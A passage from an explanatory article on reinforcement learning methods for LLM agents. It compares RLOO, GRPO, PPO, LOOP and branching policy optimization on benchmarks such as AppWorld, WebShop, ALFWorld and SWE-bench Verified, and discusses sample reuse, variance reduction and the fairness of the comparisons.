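Samples become outdated when a team takes several steps on each batch, or when training is asynchronous, with some machines generating answers while others update the policy. Even a fresh sample can have a ratio slightly different from 1, because systems often generate text with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities. Petrenko and colleagues found that a more precise 16-bit number format greatly reduced this mismatch.

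They also compared the two ways of using data on AppWorld, a benchmark that has an agent operate simulated apps, then runs tests to check whether it finished the task. RLOO took a single step on each batch, while GRPO and several variants made two passes with clipping. With the more precise number format, the agent trained with RLOO completed 79% of 168 normal tasks and 71% of 417 harder ones, the best result reported on the benchmark at the time.

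Clipping made it possible to reuse samples, but using fresh samples once gave a better policy. However, RLOO without reuse has to wait for every answer in a batch before each update, which is slow when some tasks take much longer than others. An asynchronous system with clipping could still train a better policy in the same amount of time.

### Agents that act over many steps

Agents that search, click and use tools resemble WebGPT more than chat models do, and they face the same credit-assignment problem.

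Leave-one-out baselines can work even in tasks that take many actions. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced LOOP, which combines RLOO's advantages with PPO's clipping and uses neither a value function nor a KL penalty. LOOP had the best reinforcement learning result on AppWorld until Petrenko and colleagues beat it with RLOO, training on only 90 tasks. Both methods give every action in a task the same weight. In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, LOOP behaved much like GRPO, which is another sign that GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes little difference.

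The most direct recent comparison is *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three tasks: buying products in a simulated online shop (WebShop), doing household chores described in text (ALFWorld), and fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). For every method, the paper tried three learning rates and two KL penalties and ran three random seeds.

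| Method | WebShop | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 51.3% | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| PPO | 58.2% | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| RLOO | 60.4% | 58.3% | 22.8% |
| GRPO | 62.1% | 60.5% | 24.0% |
| VinePPO | 63.5% | 61.2% | 25.1% |
| Branching | 67.8% | 66.4% | 29.8% |

The standard deviations across seeds were between 1.0 and 2.5 points, so the gaps between RLOO and GRPO are too small to mean much. But PPO came last among the reinforcement learning methods on all three tasks. The search didn't cover $\lambda$ or the value function's training, both of which Yuan and colleagues had to fix, so PPO with those fixes might have ranked higher.

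Branching policy optimization (BPO) makes a more precise comparison than RLOO. It runs one full attempt, finds the points where the policy's choice of action was least certain, and saves the state of the simulated environment at those points. From each saved state, it tries several other actions and continues each one to the end. It compares each attempt only with others from the same saved state, using a leave-one-out baseline.

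This removes the noise from events before the branch. Suppose final scores have a variance of 1, and events before a certain click account for 0.7 of it. An RLOO weight computed from four attempts has a variance of $\tfrac{4}{3}\times 1=1.33$ if the attempts run from the start, and $\tfrac{4}{3}\times 0.3=0.40$ if they run from the click. In training, the gradients' variance was 42–58% of GRPO's.

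The choice of branching point also affected the score. On WebShop, branching where the policy was least certain scored 67.8%, compared with 65.2% for equally spaced branches and 60.8% for branching where it was most certain. When the policy is confident, it tends to repeat the same action, which leaves no alternative actions to compare.

BPO's lead may be overstated, because its main configuration seems to use 13 attempts per task, while PPO, RLOO and GRPO had 8. He and colleagues say they subsampled to match, however. In a fairer comparison on WebShop, a method without branches also had 13 attempts and scored 62.4%, still 5.4 points behind BPO.

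The theory also covers only part of the algorithm. He and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for the action taken at a branch, but BPO passes part of that credit back to earlier actions. All the attempts from one branch share those actions, so comparing the attempts can't show whether the earlier actions were good.

WebGPT generated 15 extra answers after each browsing session. This was a limited form of branching, but it didn't help with the browsing decisions because they had already been made.

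Branching earlier would probably have been possible, because a program could have saved and restored the short text that WebGPT's model saw at each step. A live search engine might return different results the second time, adding some noise. Each branch would also have needed most of another browsing session, and the reward model would still have had to score the final answers accurately.
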